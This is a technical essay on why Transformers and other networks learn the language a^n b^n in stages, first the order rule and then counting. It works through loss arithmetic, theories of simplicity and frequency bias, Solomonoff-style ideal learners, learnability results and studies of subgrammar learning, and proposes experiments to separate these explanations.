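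A bigram model does far better. The first symbol is always a. After an a, the next symbol is another a 63.5 times out of 64.5 on average, and otherwise a b. After a b, the next symbol is another b with the same probability, and otherwise the end symbol. Each run of letters then adds 5.16 nats to the loss.

| Model | Expected loss per string (nats) |
|---|---|
| All three symbols equally likely | 142.8 |
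| Symbol frequencies only | 95.3 |
| Best bigram model | 10.3 |
| Full language | 4.85 |

The best bigram model never puts an a after a b, so it obeys the order rule perfectly, but it can't count. Matching this model accounts for about 94% of the fall in loss from 95.3 to 4.85 nats. (If the padding symbols also counted towards the loss during training, the share would be about 98%.) Of the remaining 5.5 nats of the fall, 5.2 come from predicting when the string ends and 0.3 from learning that every value of n is equally common, which a bigram model can't represent.

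The published losses average over padded positions. On that scale, a model of the full language would have a loss of 0.019 and a bigram model would have a loss of 0.040. The Transformer's loss was 0.022, or about 5.7 nats per string, so it had closed roughly 85% of the gap between the two.

### Repetition carries most of the signal

The order rule accounts for only part of the 94%, because a bigram model also captures the fact that symbols repeat. A model that has learned only to repeat symbols, and treats a and b alike, has a loss of at least 12.4 nats. The bigram model's loss is only 2.1 nats lower, and part of that reduction comes from learning that strings begin with a.

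The value of the order rule therefore depends on what the network has already learned:

| What the model learns next | Saving if it has only symbol frequencies | Saving if it has already learned repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 82.9 nats | – |
| Order rule | 44.2 nats | at most 2.1 nats |
| Counting rule | 5.9 nats | 5.9 nats |

The 44.2 nats come from ruling out a after any b in the frequency model. The counting figures come from having the model stop exactly when the counts match. For a model that uses only symbol frequencies, the order rule lowers the loss more than seven times as much as the counting rule, but once the network has learned repetition, the counting rule lowers it more.

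A network could well learn repetition first. A frequency model assigns a probability of about one half to b after a and to a after b, but the true probabilities are 1.6% and zero. Early training should lower both estimates at nearly the same rate, and the small difference between the true probabilities would matter only later.

If the network then learned the direction of the switch before it learned to count, it would have made the smaller gain first. The size of the gain couldn't explain that order, so simplicity would be a better explanation. It therefore matters a lot whether there was a separate repetition stage, but the published group totals can't show one.

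### What a bigram stage would look like

The probabilities of individual strings would show which stage a network had reached. The best bigram model gives no probability to aaaaaaaa, because a string never ends directly after an a, and none to bbbbbbbb, because a string never begins with b. The other seven order-rule strings of length 8, including aaaabbbb, each contain one switch and one ending, so the model gives them equal probability.

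| Stage | Order-rule strings' share of length-8 probability | aaaaaaaa and bbbbbbbb's share of the order-rule total | aaaabbbb's share of the order-rule total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol frequencies | 3.5% | 22% | 11% |
| Repetition | 97% | 97% | 0.4% |
| Bigram | 100% | 0% | 14% |
| Full language | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A network in the bigram stage should therefore give aaaabbbb one seventh of the probability it assigns to order-rule strings. If aaaabbbb's share is already well above one seventh when the order-rule group becomes dominant, the network has started to count. The loss provides a second check, since it should flatten near 0.040 per padded position in a bigram stage and near 0.048 in a repetition stage. The string probabilities behind the epoch-600 snapshot might already be enough to test the first prediction.

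This arithmetic is the same for every architecture, so it can't explain why the LSTM's order-only stage was so much shorter than the Transformer's.

### Why gradient descent learns neighbouring symbols first

At each position, the gradient for a symbol's score is the probability the model gave that symbol, minus one if the symbol was correct. After every *b*, a frequency model gives a probability of 0.496 to *a*, which never follows *b*. This happens 64.5 times in the average string. The gradients all apply to the same entry in the model's table of what can follow *b*, so they add up to 32 and lower that entry's score.

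At the bigram stage, the model gives the end symbol a probability of 1/64.5 after every b. The true end of the string pushes this probability up with a strength of 0.98, and each of the 63.5 earlier b's pushes it down with a strength of 0.016, which also adds up to 0.98. For a network that looks only at the current symbol, these pushes cancel exactly and training stalls.

To make progress, the network needs a feature that distinguishes the last b from the earlier ones, and attention can supply one. A head that averages over all the letters so far computes the share that are b's, which reaches 50% exactly where the string should end. In the longest string, that share is already 49.8% one symbol earlier, so stopping exactly is harder than stopping approximately. Stopping approximately still helps, because narrowing the end down to ten equally likely positions would reduce the loss on the b's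 and the end symbol from 5.2 nats to 2.3. We should therefore expect a period in which near misses such as aaaaabbb remain likely after more lopsided strings have become rare.

*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) found stalls of this kind in a related task, in which networks predict each symbol from the few before it using statistics they gather from the current sequence. When the correct solution used the three preceding symbols, the test loss paused at levels matching those of models that used fewer. The paper also proves that these simpler solutions are nearly stationary, meaning that the gradient there approaches zero as the weights and the sequence length grow. Early in training, models of natural text also track single-word frequencies before word-pair frequencies.

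### Strong correlations and saddle points

A two-layer linear network shows how modest differences in signal can turn into separate stages of learning. Suppose it has two independent features whose correlations with the desired output have strengths 2 and 1. While the weights are small, each feature's weights grow exponentially at a rate equal to its strength. If they all start at 0.001, the weaker feature's weights have reached only 0.03 when the stronger feature's weights reach 1. The output depends on the product of the two layers' weights, so the weaker feature contributes only 0.001, a thousandth of what the stronger feature contributes.

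The example is a special case of a theorem in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025), which presents the broadest recent theory of why networks learn in stages. A saddle point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall in some direction. Training slows near a saddle point, so the loss plateaus. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best solution available to a narrow network remains a stationary point in any wider network of the same kind, and it is usually a saddle. They argue that training can move from one such saddle to the next, using one more unit each time. A unit can be a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head, and a simple solution is one that needs few units.

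By that count, the bigram solution for a^n b^n is simpler than counting, which the full language requires. The bigram solution uses only the current symbol, so it needs no attention, while counting needs at least one head. This extends the theory beyond the cases that Zhang and colleagues analyse, but it gives "easier" a meaning that doesn't depend on the learning curves.

However, the theory doesn't compare the effects of simplicity and signal strength. In the two-feature example, both features are equally simple because each needs one unit. The one with the stronger correlation is learned first, and the number of units only describes how far training has progressed. In a simplified form of attention, the stages arise instead because heads grow at different speeds, depending on their random starting weights. If that also holds for ordinary attention, the length of the bigram plateau could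 vary a lot from seed to seed.

The a^n b^n runs meet some of the theory's assumptions and break others. Each batch contained the whole training set, so the gradients were exact apart from dropout. But the theory's detailed results are for two-layer networks with small starting weights and infinitesimal steps, and the linear theorem also assumes a squared-error loss. The size of the starting weights matters a great deal. In the example above, starting weights of 0.1 instead of 0.001 would let the weaker feature contribute a tenth as much as the stronger one, and the stages would begin to overlap.

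The choice of optimiser could matter even more. AdamW divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a weight with a small but steady gradient can move almost as fast as one with a large gradient. That should weaken the link between the size of a signal and how soon the network learns it. Mészáros and colleagues tried two optimisers and three learning rates but reported only their effect on prompt completion, not on the order of learning. Repeating the runs with plain gradient descent would show whether the order-only stage gets longer.

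The theory is incomplete for deeper networks. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* shows that the best route away from the starting point favours a single dominant direction in the deeper layers, but only suggests that later stages follow the same pattern. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) says that proving results for the whole of training is an open problem, especially for deeper networks. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) says that no general result describes how deep networks should move from simple solutions with high loss to complex ones with low loss.

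### Frequent or simple?

Older work describes the stages of learning in terms of statistics. In 2023, Refinetti and colleagues showed that networks trained as classifiers first learn how the class averages differ, then how pairs of input features vary together, and only later patterns involving three or more features. Belrose and colleagues extended this to real data in 2024. The stages in a^n b^n would follow the same progression, from symbol frequencies, which involve one position, to the bigram model, which involves two neighbouring positions, to the counting rule, which involves the whole string.

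Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, review these findings and raise the possibility that networks may be biased only towards patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that the patterns common in nature, or in the data people collect, happen to be simple. If so, the simplicity bias found in experiments on ordinary data would really be a frequency bias. The same objection applies to a^n b^n, where the regularities between neighbouring symbols are simpler and far more frequent than the match between the counts.

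Researchers can answer the objection by controlling frequency and complexity separately. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. Each feature determined one output, so learning either would remove about the same amount of loss. Across ten seeds, the networks still learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much more slowly, though they eventually got both right.

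Lampinen and colleagues also varied how common a feature was in the training data and found that this affected how strongly the networks represented it. *Representation biases* (2025) cites their work as evidence that how common a feature is, as well as how simple it is, affects which features networks learn first.

A harsher test is to make the complex feature much more useful than the simple ones. Paren did this with parities of hidden subsets of bits, which are harder to learn when the subset is larger. Five weak features each matched the correct label 60% of the time, and one strong feature always matched it. On its own, a weak feature reduces the loss by 0.02 nats per example, while the strong one reduces it by 0.69, about 34 times as much. Yet with 8,000 training examples, Transformers and perceptrons both struggled to use the strong feature once it spanned ten or more bits, even though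 it would have lowered the loss most. When the weak features had only two bits each, the failures began at 14 bits. Fresh examples at every step helped the perceptrons but often made the Transformers worse.

These results rule out the crudest version of the loss explanation, that networks learn features in order of how much each would eventually lower the loss. A better version would use the gradient available at the time. Parity is an extreme case because no smaller group of the relevant bits gives any information about the answer. Until the network has combined all of them, almost no gradient points towards the solution, however much the solution would lower the loss.

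*SGD Learning on Neural Networks* turns this idea into a measure called the leap, which is roughly the largest number of new inputs a network has to combine at once before it makes any progress. The paper's main conjecture, proved only for a restricted class of cases, is that training time grows as the number of inputs raised to the power of the leap, or squared if the leap is less than two. With the 32 inputs that Lampinen and colleagues used, the easy feature would take on the order of 32², or about 1,000 steps, and the hard feature 32⁴, or about a million. These figures ignore constant factors, and Lampinen and colleagues used a different kind of network, but the estimates suggest how two features with equal rewards can differ so much in learning speed.

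Evidence from parity shows that complexity can outweigh signal. But unlike parity, counting reduces the loss even when it is only approximate, so the parity evidence doesn't establish how much complexity matters when both rules are fairly easy to learn.

The two explanations also overlap. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) analyses how an update on one training example changes the model's predictions on others, and reports that networks learn more structured mappings faster. One possible reason can be seen in the order rule, which depends only on the preceding symbol. The same correction therefore applies at dozens of positions in every string, and the updates reinforce each other. The rule applies this often partly because it is simple. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) combines simplicity and loss differently, as a trade-off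 between the length of a description and how well it fits the data.

### Changing the signal without changing the rules

To separate the explanations for a^n b^n, researchers could keep the strings the same and change how much each symbol counts. Suppose the loss on the end symbol counts 64 times as much as the loss on a letter. The best possible model stays the same, because the full language already predicts the end with certainty. Both rules are exactly as complex as before, but the savings change:

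| What the model learns after symbol frequencies | Ordinary loss | End symbol counts 64 times |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 82.9 | 83.3 |
| Order rule | 44.2 | 51.9 |
| Counting rule | 5.9 | 122.6 |

If the size of the reduction in loss determines which rule is learned first, strings with equal counts but the wrong order, such as aabaabbb and bbbbaaaa, should now gain probability first. If simplicity determines it, strings that follow the order rule should still gain probability first. Testing a series of weights, perhaps 1, 4, 16 and 64, would be more informative than testing a single extreme one. If the stage in which the model has learned only the order rule shrank steadily as the weight increased, that would show that the size of the reduction affects learning, even if the model never learned the counting rule first.

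If the network learned order first at every weight, that would show a bias towards what is easy for the architecture, but not necessarily towards short programs. The network can read the current symbol directly, but it has to build a feature that compares the counts before the larger reward produces a useful gradient.

The language of nested round and square brackets, whose two rules are equally simple, would allow the opposite test. Researchers could make round brackets nine times as common as square ones in some training sets and reverse the ratio in others. If networks consistently learned the rule for the more common bracket first, that would show that frequency alone can make them learn one rule before another.

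Shortening the a^n b^n strings would be a less useful test because it would make the counting rule easier and also increase its share of the fall in loss. If n stopped at 4, the network would have to count only to four, and the bigram stage would account for 59% of the fall in loss after symbol frequencies are learned, compared with 94% in the original data.

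## Would an ideal learner that favours short explanations follow the same order?

Mészáros and colleagues support their explanation of the learning curves with a theory of how an ideal learner should predict. This learner considers every possible explanation of its data and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. No computer can calculate these weights, so they offer the theory as a guide for building and judging real models. They argue informally that the ideal learner would learn the order rule first and a^n b^n afterwards, as their Transformer did. That can happen if the learner sees the strings a few at a time, but the Transformer had all of them from the start.

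### Solomonoff's prior

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to predict any sequence without knowing what kind of process produced it. The learner averages the predictions of all computable explanations:

p_S(x) = Σ_i w_i × p_i(x), with w_i = 2^(−K(p_i))

In this formula, x is a sequence, each p_i is an explanation that assigns probabilities to sequences, and K(p_i) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes those probabilities. (Strictly, the program only has to approximate the probabilities from below, and they may add up to less than one because some programs never finish.) The sum keeps every explanation that fits the observations, a principle that goes back to Epicurus. The weights apply Occam's razor, since each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's weight.

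In *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered*, Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013) explain the weights by imagining monkeys that type computer programs at random. A monkey is far more likely to type a particular short program than a particular long one. If it types bits, its chance of producing a given 10-bit program is 1 in 1,024, compared with about 1 in a billion for a given 30-bit program.

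After each symbol, the learner multiplies each explanation's weight by the probability that explanation gave the symbol, then rescales the weights. An explanation that gave the symbol zero probability drops to zero weight, and one that gave it a low probability loses weight relative to those that gave it a higher one. If a computable process produced the sequence, the learner's predictions converge to the true probabilities. This holds for any positive starting weights, so with enough data the preference for short programs stops mattering.

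### A predictor for impossible prompts

The convergence result doesn't determine what should follow an impossible prompt like abba. Solomonoff's learner takes a single long sequence as input, so testing it on abba would require adding the prompt to the end of the training strings. The learner would then treat abba as more evidence and could reasonably infer that its source was never a^n b^n. A trained network's weights don't change when it receives a prompt.

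Mészáros and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story. Bob's language model produces the training strings. His enemy Charlie takes a partial string from the model and changes it into something the model would never write. Alice, who has seen the training strings, must guess how Bob's model will continue the altered string. She can learn about Bob's model from the training strings, but not from the altered one, because Charlie tampered with it.

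Their predictor therefore learns from the training set D and leaves the prompt out of the evidence:

p_R(next symbol | prompt, D) = Σ_i w_i(D) × p_i(next symbol | prompt)

w_i(D) = w_i × p_i(D) / Σ_j w_j × p_j(D)

The second line is Bayes' rule. An explanation's new weight is its starting weight multiplied by the probability it gave to the training data, divided by the total so that the weights add up to one. (Mészáros and colleagues print the true probability of the data as the denominator, but the weights only add up to one if it is the learner's own average, as in Solomonoff's version. This doesn't affect which explanation leads.)

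They also define an explanation differently, as a list of next-symbol rules that covers every possible prompt. Whole-string probabilities aren't enough, because calculating the next-symbol probability after an impossible prompt means dividing zero by zero. In the paper's small example, sequences have two binary symbols, and the first is always 1. In one list of rules, 0 is always followed by 0, and in another, 0 is always followed by 1. Both lists give every complete sequence the same probability, and they differ only in what they predict after a first symbol of 0, which never occurs.

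For prompts like these, the starting weights matter however much data the learner sees. Suppose two explanations predict a^n b^n perfectly, but after the prompt abbb the first adds two a's to balance the counts and the second stops. Both give every training string the same probability, so each new string multiplies their weights by the same factor. If the first is five bits shorter, it starts with 32 times the weight of the second, and that ratio is unchanged after a million strings. Mészáros and colleagues chose the weights 2^(−K) so that the simplest explanation would determine the prediction in such cases.

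The order rule and the full language give different probabilities to the training strings, so an ideal learner's preference between them can shift as the data grow.

### How can a learner recover from a guess that is too large?

A learner that adopts the order rule first starts with a language that is too large. Research on learnability, the study of which languages a learner could identify from examples, has long treated this as a trap. In E. Mark Gold's 1967 framework, a learner sees examples one at a time and names a language after each. It succeeds if it eventually names the right language and then never changes its answer.

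Suppose the true language is a^n b^n and the learner guesses the order rule. Every string it sees obeys the order rule, so no example can contradict the guess. If the true language is the order rule and the learner guesses a^n b^n, a string like aab will eventually contradict the guess. Gold proved that no learner can identify every regular language, or every context-free language, from correct examples alone.

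Under the Subset Principle, associated with Dana Angluin and Robert Berwick, a learner avoids the trap by guessing the smallest language that fits the examples. Such a learner would start with a^n b^n and move to the order rule only if an example didn't fit. The Transformer learned the order rule first and still reached a^n b^n, although it never saw a string labelled as wrong.

A learner can recover if it assigns probabilities to strings, because the absence of unequal strings then counts as evidence. In *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, de Marcken (1996) compares two grammars for strings such as aba and abba. The tight grammar allows only one or more b's between two a's, and the loose grammar allows any string of a's and b's. With simple choices for the probabilities, the tight grammar gives aba a probability of 1/2 and the loose grammar gives it 1/128. Although both grammars accept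 the string, seeing it once multiplies the odds in favour of the tight grammar by 64. As de Marcken notes, a learner without probabilities would need a special rule, such as the Subset Principle, to prefer the tight grammar.

Cognitive scientists call this the size principle. If a concept's members are all equally likely, each has a probability of one divided by the number of members, so every example that fits both a smaller and a larger concept favours the smaller one. *Flexible Compositional Learning of Structured Visual Concepts* (2021) uses the principle to model how people generalise from a few pictures, and credits it to Joshua Tenenbaum's 1999 work. Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths later made it part of a general theory of how people generalise.

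The argument assumes that the examples are a fair sample, which Gold did not assume. Yang and Piantadosi (2022), in *One model for the learning of language*, object that his worst-case analysis in effect allows for a parent who deliberately misleads a child. But a probabilistic learner can be misled too. If a teacher whose language had only the order rule showed only strings with equal numbers of a's and b's, the learner would wrongly settle on a^n b^n.

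Hsu and colleagues describe the same reasoning in terms of code length. A learner can record what it has heard by writing down a grammar and then encoding each sentence with that grammar, using log2(1/p) bits for a sentence of probability p. Adding a restriction lengthens the grammar but shortens the encoded sentences, so with enough sentences the total becomes shorter. In one of their examples, a language repeats "Hi! Bye!" forever. A grammar that specifies the alternation takes more bits to write down than one that treats each word as a coin flip, but it saves one bit on every word, so its total is shorter once the words outnumber the extra bits. They argue that children could learn this way, without being corrected, that "He is taller than she's" is wrong.

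### Seven bits per string

Suppose that under the full language, a^n b^n, n is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 128. Under the order rule alone, suppose that the numbers of a's and b's are independent and each is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 128. Each training string then has a probability of 1/128 under the full language and 1/16,384 under the order rule. The ratio is 128, or 2^7, so each string provides seven bits of evidence for the full language.

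Suppose also that the program for the full language is 20 bits longer. The learner then starts with odds of about a million to one in favour of the order rule.

| Strings seen | Odds of order rule to full language | aaaabbbb's share of the length-8 total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 14.3% |
| 1 | 8,192 to 1 | 14.5% |
| 2 | 64 to 1 | 33% |
| 3 | 1 to 2 | 98% |
| 4 | 1 to 256 | over 99.9% |

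Three strings are enough because, if the language had only the order rule, the chance that all three had equal numbers of a's and b's would be about one in two million.

The last column shows the kind of narrowing that Mészáros and colleagues describe. At first aaaabbbb is one of seven equally likely strings of length 8, but later it has almost all the probability. Strings that break the order rule never gain probability. The change is abrupt and begins before the full language becomes the leading explanation. After two strings the full language has only 1.5% of the weight, but it assigns aaaabbbb 128 times the probability that the order rule does, so the string's share has already more than doubled.

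The order depends on the assumed handicap of 20 bits. If the handicap is less than seven bits, the full language leads after a single string. If the full language has the shorter program, as it seems to when programs generate whole strings, it leads from the start.

An even tighter explanation would be a list of the strings seen so far. A learner that followed the Subset Principle without limiting the languages it could consider would choose this list. For an ideal learner, the list doesn't shorten the total description. Specifying a string within a^n b^n takes seven bits, so listing a string that appears only once can't save more than seven bits. In a similar example from de Marcken, encoding the text "themanonthemoon" letter by letter takes 42 bits. Adding "the" to the vocabulary reduces the total to 40, but storing the entire text as one word raises it to 48.

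### A program-learning model

Yang and Piantadosi built a model that learns languages by searching for programs. It combines basic operations, such as joining strings, flipping a weighted coin and letting a function call itself, and scores each program by how simple it is and how well it explains the examples. They tested it on 56 simple formal languages, giving it only correct examples. It learned both a^n b^n and languages that no context-free grammar can describe, such as a^n b^n c^n. In *Reply to Kodner et al* (Piantadosi and Yang, 2022), they emphasise that the model compares programs, in response to critics who said it converts its hypotheses into context-free grammars.

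The program it found for a^n b^n puts an a at the start and a b at the end, then flips a coin to decide whether to insert another such string between them, so the same flips determine the number of both letters. As in the earlier comparison of informal programs, the order rule alone would probably need a longer program. Simplicity and fit would then both favour a^n b^n, and an ideal learner would have no reason to adopt the order rule first.

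A real search might still pass through the order rule, because it can't consider every program at once. To guide their search, Yang and Piantadosi give partial credit to programs that get the beginning of a string right. Without it, a program that generates only a's would get no credit for explaining ab or aab, and would score no better than a useless program. The programs such a learner tries along the way depend partly on this kind of scoring choice, which has no counterpart in Solomonoff's prior.

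Their measurements could reveal an order-rule stage. They include recall, which is high when the learner's strings cover the target language, and precision, which is high when the learner produces few strings outside it. A learner that had learned only the order rule would have high recall and low precision.

### The Transformer had all the data from the start

In the seven-bit example, the learner favours the order rule only while it has seen fewer than three strings. But the Transformer's first update already used the complete training set, which favours the full language by 128 × 7 = 896 bits. Subtracting a 20-bit handicap leaves 876 bits, so an ideal learner with this training set would have no doubt about the full language.

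For the order rule to have more weight than the other rule after all 128 strings, its program would have to be more than 896 bits shorter, equivalent to 112 characters of plain text. It would then keep the greater weight permanently, because the training set never grows. Whatever the difference in program length, an ideal learner gives the rules a single set of weights for a given training set, with no intermediate stages.

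The formula of Mészáros and colleagues has no term for training time, so their statement that the algorithm "will first learn (R2)" makes sense only if "first" means "with fewer examples". To apply the statement to the learning curves, they have to treat training time as a stand-in for sample size, and they don't explain why this is justified.

Counting every presentation of a string as a new example doesn't work. By update 600, when the snapshot shows the order-rule strings gaining, the Transformer had processed 76,800 strings, whereas an ideal learner with a 20-bit handicap would have switched after three strings.

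A better assumption would be that the network behaves as if each string counted for only a fraction of an example, and that this fraction grows during training. With a 20-bit handicap, the switch would then come when the fraction reached 20/896, or about 2%. Something similar happens in linear regression, where stopping gradient descent early has much the same effect as a stronger penalty on large weights, and so gives the data less influence relative to the learner's prior preferences. However, that penalty depends on the size of the weights, which is very different from the length of a program. The ideal-learner account also can't explain why the fraction would grow at a particular rate in a Transformer.

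The explanation based on gradient descent doesn't have this problem, because it predicts a bigram stage even when all the data are available from the start.

### Switches as the data grow

There is better evidence that networks resemble an ideal learner in how they respond to sample size. Marty and colleagues model a network as a learner that minimises a total cost:

total cost = bits to describe the model + N × average bits to encode each example

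When the number of training examples, N, is small, the model's description makes up most of the total length, so the learner prefers a simple model even if it predicts poorly. With more examples, a complex model's better predictions can shorten the encoding of the data by more than its longer description adds. The learner should switch to the complex model at the N where the two total lengths cross.

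They tested this on images of handwritten digits, which small networks had to classify as below five or not. In one experiment the digit's shape always gave the right answer, and its colour gave the right answer 75% of the time. Networks trained on few images relied mainly on colour, and those trained on more images relied on shape.

In another experiment, shape predicted the right answer 85% of the time and colour was useless on its own. Each image also had a pattern of pixels along its right edge that determined what the colour meant. The pattern and colour together always gave the right answer, but a network had to memorise 100 patterns to use them. Networks relied on shape when they had a moderate amount of training data and switched to the patterns when they had more. The switch made them less reliable on new kinds of image, so their preference for simple features had been protecting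 them.

To predict the switch points, Marty and colleagues needed to know how many bits each model would take to describe. They estimated this by training networks on data in which only one feature was informative and adding up the excess loss on new examples until the network had learned the feature. They then varied the noise in the features and the number of patterns. The predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976.

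"Simple" here means that this kind of network can learn the feature from few examples, so the result doesn't show a preference for low Kolmogorov complexity. The prediction isn't circular, though, because it was based on separate measurements of each feature and then applied to cases where features competed. The networks also switched between features more gradually than the theory implies, probably because a network can partly rely on both near the switch point.

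The main limitation for a^n b^n is that they trained a new network for each dataset size until it stopped improving, so their curves compare the final states of many networks. The a^n b^n curves follow one network through training on a fixed dataset. The feature that networks end up using could change at the predicted dataset size without any single network moving from the simpler feature to the other during training.

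### An ideal learner could skip the order rule

Mészáros and colleagues infer that the ideal learner will adopt the order rule first if that rule's program is much shorter than the one for the full language. This argument is incomplete, because under the cost formula the order rule must also have a lower cost than anything simpler, including a model that has only learned that symbols tend to repeat.

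In bits rather than nats, the training-set loss per string is 17.9 for the repetition model, 14.9 for the best bigram model, and 7 for a model of the full language. Learning the order rule after repetition therefore saves about 3 bits per string, and then learning to count saves another 7.9.

Suppose the bigram model takes 10 more bits to describe than the repetition model, and the full language takes another 20. The repetition model still gives the shortest total description of model and data after two strings, but the full language does after three. The bigram model never does, so the learner goes straight from repetition to a^n b^n.

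If the full language takes 60 more bits than the bigram model instead of 20, the order rule does get its own stage, from the fourth string to the seventh. In general, this stage appears only if counting adds more than about 2.6 times as many bits as the order rule adds. Researchers could estimate these bit counts for a Transformer with the method that Marty and colleagues used.

### Separating examples from updates

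Researchers could test directly whether training time acts like sample size. They could, for example, train separate networks on 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 128 different strings, then check whether each network produces equal counts at lengths it never saw. If the networks resemble the ideal learner, those trained on few strings should learn a simpler rule and those trained on many should learn the full language. Results from the smallest training sets would be hard to interpret, because a network that sees the same two strings thousands of times may memorise them.

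A cleaner test would draw one new random string for each update, so that the number of examples equals the number of updates. Each example would still favour the full language by seven bits. If the network took 1,000 updates to start counting, program length alone could explain the delay only if the full language's program were about 7,000 bits longer than the easier rule's. Any plausible program for comparing two counts is far shorter than that.

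The researchers could then repeat the run with ten updates on each string before drawing the next. The network should start to count after about as many strings as before if the timing depends on the number of examples, but after about a tenth as many if it depends on the number of updates.

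## Does the same order appear in other grammars and in natural text?

The learning curves for a^n b^n come from one very small language. In *Unraveling Syntax* (October 2025, revised June 2026), Laura Schulz, Daniel Mitropolsky and Tomaso Poggio studied richer grammars, where some parts are much simpler than others. They found that small Transformers improved on the simple and complicated parts of a grammar at the same time. If networks generally learn easier things first, they should have improved on the simple parts first.

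### How the loss splits

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for replacing symbols. Two rules are enough to generate a^n b^n: S can be replaced with aSb or with ab. Applying the first rule three times and then the second once turns S into aaaabbbb. A probabilistic grammar also gives each rule a probability, which determines how often each string occurs.

Schulz and colleagues define two kinds of subgrammar. An inner subgrammar generates everything that one of the grammar's symbols can turn into, such as the noun phrases inside English sentences. An outer subgrammar keeps only some of the rules, so it generates a simplified version of the whole language.

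Their main theorem is about the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is the amount by which a model's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss:

KL(whole grammar) = sum of KL over its top-level inner subgrammars + sum of KL over the fixed strings between them

The proof relies on a next-token model's log probability for a string being a sum with one term per symbol. Each symbol comes from either a subgrammar or the fixed text between subgrammars, so grouping the terms by source splits the loss exactly. Each subgrammar's share is an average over everything that can come before it, because a model may predict the same phrase better in one place than in another. The same split applies to any smaller subgrammars within a subgrammar.

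Recursion multiplies the model's errors. Suppose that replacing the start symbol produces R new copies of it on average, and that the model predicts each subgrammar equally well wherever it occurs. The total divergence is then the sum of the divergences for the other parts, divided by 1 − R. In one example, S becomes either x or (S and S). If it becomes x 90% of the time, R is 0.2 and the total is 1.25 times the divergence for a single level. If it becomes x only 55% of the time, R is 0.9 and the total is ten times the divergence for a single level.

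The split holds for any next-token model at any point in training, so it is consistent with any order of learning. A model could perfect one part before starting on another, or improve on all of them together.

### Parts that improve together

Schulz and colleagues tested which of these happens by training Transformers with one to four layers and plotting the divergence for each part of the grammar. Every string in their first grammar had three sections separated by fixed markers: a short arithmetic expression, a string of the form a^n c b^n, and a run of x's. The run of x's is by far the simplest because the chance of another x is always the same. In a second grammar, each string contained only one of the three. With both grammars, the networks improved on all parts in parallel. The same happened with a grammar of nested levels and one for simple English-like sentences.

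Schulz and colleagues' proof that subgrammars are learned in parallel depends on a strong assumption, and they state the result informally. They assume that a gradient step that helps with one subgrammar never makes the model worse at another. Since the loss is a sum over subgrammars, the full gradient is too, so training should improve all of them together. They believe their networks meet this condition, because even a tiny network has capacity to spare for such small grammars, but they haven't tested it.

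The assumption rules out interference between the parts, but it still allows the network to learn one of them late. If a subgrammar gives almost no gradient early in training, as parity does, it could meet the condition while the network makes hardly any progress on it until much later. The result also doesn't limit how much faster a network can learn one part than another.

One of the parts, a^n c b^n, is nearly the same language as a^n b^n, so these networks may have learned its order rule before its counting rule. The published curves can't show this because they don't separate the two rules, but we can calculate the loss expected from a model that has learned only the order. The grammar adds another a and b with probability 0.6, so the average string has 1.5 of each. A bigram model would get the order right but lose 1.68 nats per string because it can't determine when the b's should stop.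 About 0.8 nats would appear in the curve for a^n c b^n, and the other 0.9 in the curve for the fixed markers, because a marker follows the last b. A plateau at those levels would mean the network had learned order before counting within this part, even while improving on all three parts in parallel.

A model can also reach a low loss without learning to count. Schulz and colleagues trained a Transformer on nested brackets until its loss was very low, then gave it longer and longer prompts. The error stayed low when the extra brackets were already closed but grew when they were still open, although the correct next-symbol prediction was the same in every case. Deeply nested strings are rare in training, so mistakes on them add little to the average loss.

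### Stages that depend on the amount of data

In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) found that learning happened in stages. Their grammars generate strings from a tree of fixed shape. In one set of experiments, a hidden symbol at the top became a pair of symbols, each of those became another pair, and a third round produced a string of eight. Each level had 32 symbols, and each hidden symbol had eight possible pairs, which the researchers picked at random when they created the grammar. They trained a Transformer to predict the eighth symbol from the first seven.

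The seventh symbol is the most informative about the eighth because the two come from the same pair. The fifth and sixth share only a more distant ancestor with the eighth, and the first four share only the top of the tree. Each step up the tree weakens the correlation with the eighth symbol by a factor of eight. A network can use a correlation only if it stands out from the random noise in the training set. This noise shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so each further level should require 64 times as much data. The formula in the paper gives thresholds of about 340, 22,000 and 1.4 million examples.

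| Part of the string the network can use | Examples needed for the correlations | Average number of symbols that could come last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32 |
| Previous symbol | 340 | 8.7 |
| Previous three symbols | 22,000 | 3.1 |
| All seven symbols | 1.4 million | 1.7 |

The loss fell in steps near the predicted training-set sizes. Cagnetta and Wyart also trained Transformers on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles, and limited how much earlier text each network could see. With a shorter limit, extra training data stopped helping sooner, as their theory predicts.

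Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, let the shape of the tree vary. A hidden symbol could become either two or three symbols, so a learner also had to work out where each phrase began and ended. The same text could also be parsed in more than one way, as in "the complex houses", which may be a noun phrase or a noun followed by a verb. The task was to identify the hidden symbol at the top of the tree. The paper describes an algorithm that finds which neighbouring pairs and triples correlate with this symbol, uses them to infer the lowest level of rules, and then repeats the process one level up. Both convolutional networks and Transformers needed about as much data as predicted from the algorithm.

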